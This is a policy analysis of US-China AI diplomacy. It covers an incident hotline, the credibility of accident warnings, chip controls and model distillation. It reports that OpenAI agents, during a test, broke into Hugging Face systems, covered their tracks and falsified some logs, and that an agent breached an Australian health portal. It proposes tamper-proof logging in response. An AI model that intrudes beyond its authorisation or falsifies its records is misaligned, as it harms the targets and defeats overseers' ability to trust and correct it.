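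Both companies were American, so the attack caused no diplomatic crisis. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders from an American firm covering their tracks, and could reasonably have suspected an American intelligence operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate. The danger extends to foreign targets, since Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

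The US government could not have given an early warning in July, because OpenAI itself didn't know. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The timing of a notice affects whether a rival should believe it. Suppose the victim thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that a government whose company has had an accident gives a prompt warning 80% of the time, while an attacker does so 10% of the time as a trick. A prompt warning should then raise the victim's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 89%. If the government calls the intrusion an accident only after the victim complains, the victim learns almost nothing, because an attacker would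 make the same excuse.

The channel could also make matters worse. On the same figures, if no warning comes, the probability that the incident was an accident falls to 18%, so a government that did not know about its own company's accident would look guilty for staying silent. If the victim understood that the other government would learn of only one accident in five in time to warn anyone, silence would lower the probability only to 47%, but the channel would then rarely carry a useful warning. The duty on companies to report accidents may therefore matter more than the telephone line.

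A late notice needs better evidence. OpenAI could have shown Chinese investigators the agents' messages and the test plan, but the investigators would have had reason to doubt the other records of agents that had falsified some logs. To address this, developers could keep records where their agents can't alter them and give the other government a daily cryptographic commitment to those records. A developer could later reveal the entries for the days in question and prove that nobody had rewritten them. This wouldn't show that the test was genuine, since an intelligence service could stage one as cover.

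The full records would also reveal how the agents got in and how well they worked together. A government might have to disclose its company's capabilities to prove that the incident was an accident. It could share only the parts about motive, but the rival would wonder what it had left out. A hotline doesn't remove this transparency–security trade-off.

### Chip controls and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies already couldn't buy the best American chips directly, but they could rent them in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, and train models there. The new rule restricts this remote access. China threatened countermeasures on 17 November and, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, called the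 restrictions "economic coercion".

The rule gives China a strong reason not to declare its computing power. A declaration that a Chinese company rented 20,000 chips at a particular data centre would help American officials cut off the supply within weeks, whereas the location of a missile base helps an attacker only in a war.

American companies worry that rivals will copy their models. A developer can send a rival's model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that protecting intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda for the September talks, but the AI passages in the two governments' texts do not mention it.

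The suspicion makes joint testing harder, because an inspector who questions a model enough to test it thoroughly might also collect enough answers to help copy it. Sealed joint testing, which releases only a pass or a fail, would largely prevent this. Exchanging general testing practices avoids the problem altogether, since neither side needs access to the other's models.

Bessent has also made it harder to discuss accidents fairly. In the interview where he described the understanding on military AI, he said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026), but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were built with American models. Because Bessent leads the American side, his claim may make Chinese officials wonder whether he would treat a notice from China as a warning or as an admission of guilt.

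### How much to expect

On the hopeful view, a modest exchange can be useful in itself and make later ones easier. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest place to start is a conversation about how each side sees the risks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. Encouragingly, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip rule, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety.

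Sceptics see little room for anything larger. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan himself considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two governments also want different things from the talks. Bessent says the United States must stay ahead. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

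These views partly overlap. McGuire accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, and most of the hopeful experts don't predict a treaty. They disagree more about whether small steps lead to larger ones, and three summits in seven months are too few to tell. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests judging success by whether officials turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. For the incident channel, that would mean a published threshold and a named office at each end, neither of which appeared to exist by early December.
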